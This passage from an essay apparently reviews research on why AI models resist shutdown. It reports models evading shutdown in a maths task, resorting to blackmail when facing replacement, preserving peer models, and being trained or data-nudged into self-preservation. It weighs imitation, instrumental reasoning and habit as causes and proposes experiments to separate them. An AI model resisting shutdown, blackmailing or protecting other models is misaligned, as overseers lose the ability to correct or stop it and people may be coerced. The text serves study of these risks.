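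Turning back is not clear evidence that the agent valued its life, even though it looks like self-preservation overriding an instruction. Agents that went into the poison got only about half as far as agents on the safe path, presumably because it killed them. Since a dead agent can't collect treasure, an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to go in. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before it died.

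### What shutdown experiments have found

Other researchers have tested whether models will let people turn them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to avoid being shut down between 88% and 95% of the time.

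When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then studied a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Resistance disappeared once they made clear that the shutdown took priority and told the models how to comply. It did not return when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers. A strong wish to survive should have led to resistance in both cases. In this experiment, the models seem to have been trying mainly to finish the maths.

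That explanation doesn't cover every case. In 2025, Anthropic ran a version of the blackmail scenario in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Some models' outputs cited being unable to verify the replacement's priorities, which would be an instrumental reason to resist, while others stated only that self-preservation was critical.

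AI models also sometimes act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human data to protect others, as people protect their families and even strangers. Saving another model does not necessarily help with the task, so the behaviour is hard to explain as a way of completing it. But a model might save another because it expects help in return.

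### Imitation, instrumental reasoning or habit

A model might resist shutdown for any of three main reasons. It might be imitating people or fictional AI systems that fight to survive. It might work out that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. Or training might have rewarded it for getting past obstacles, leaving the model with a habit that it also applies to shutdown.

Imitation is the best-supported explanation for the behavior in the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced blackmail by changing the text about AI that a model was trained on. Imitation also explains why some models produce language about survival when nothing is at stake. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the large amount of human writing in which people plead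 for their lives. However, a model that produces such language may not act to preserve itself.

Instrumental reasoning fits the maths experiment well, because the models stopped resisting once they had no work left to protect. Such reasoning doesn't require a model to resemble people. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* (If Anyone Builds It) that AI systems will act as if they want things because this helps them succeed, just as a chess program defends its queen.

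Habit could produce the same behaviour in the maths experiment, even if the model didn't think about the consequences of shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a suggestion by Palisade's researchers that the resistance comes partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. If a model earns points only for finished answers, training will strengthen any tendency to get round whatever stops it from finishing.

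Other experiments show that training can create such habits, whether or not it did so here. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single-question examples to argue for their continued operation by pointing to unfinished work and the knowledge they would lose. When the models were tested in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns each, those trained with the best method showed strong self-preserving behaviour. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

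Training data can make a model resist shutdown without mentioning shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find small sets of ordinary-looking examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 sets for eight kinds of behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of the sets predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that developers might not notice if they used such data by accident, though it doesn't show how often they do, because the searches were designed to find it.

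To tell the three explanations apart, researchers could train three versions of the same model. One would train on text with stories of people or AI systems fighting to stay alive removed. Another would train on the usual text, but in reinforcement learning it would receive full reward for stopping whenever it was told to, even if the task was unfinished. The third would get the usual training. The researchers would then threaten to shut down each version, sometimes in the middle of a task and sometimes after telling it that nobody needed the result any more.

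| Cause of resistance | Text without survival stories | Full marks for stopping | Nobody needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Much less resistance | Little change, unless the model learns a new role | Still resists if the scene is dramatic |
| Instrumental reasoning | Little change | Less only if the model comes to value stopping | Stops resisting |
| Habit | Little change | Much less resistance | May still resist |

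The last column gives the best way to tell instrumental reasoning from habit. An AI greenhouse manager that resists shutdown only to save its tomatoes should stop resisting when its owner sells the greenhouse for demolition. One with a habit of getting past obstacles might keep trying to stay on. Researchers could check for the same habit with obstacles that don't threaten the manager, such as a locked file it has no permission to open.

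Removing every survival story would be difficult because so much human writing involves survival, and it might damage the model's understanding of people. A cheaper version of the experiment would train copies of one existing model differently, but every copy would keep what the original had already learned. Researchers could also measure the "afraid" and "desperate" vectors during each test, and weaken them to see whether resistance falls. That would show whether emotion-like patterns contribute to the resistance, though they could contribute under any of the three explanations.

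The answer may well differ between scenarios. On present evidence, removing survival stories from the training text would probably reduce blackmail more than it would reduce resistance in the maths experiment. Changing what earns full marks seems more likely to reduce that resistance.
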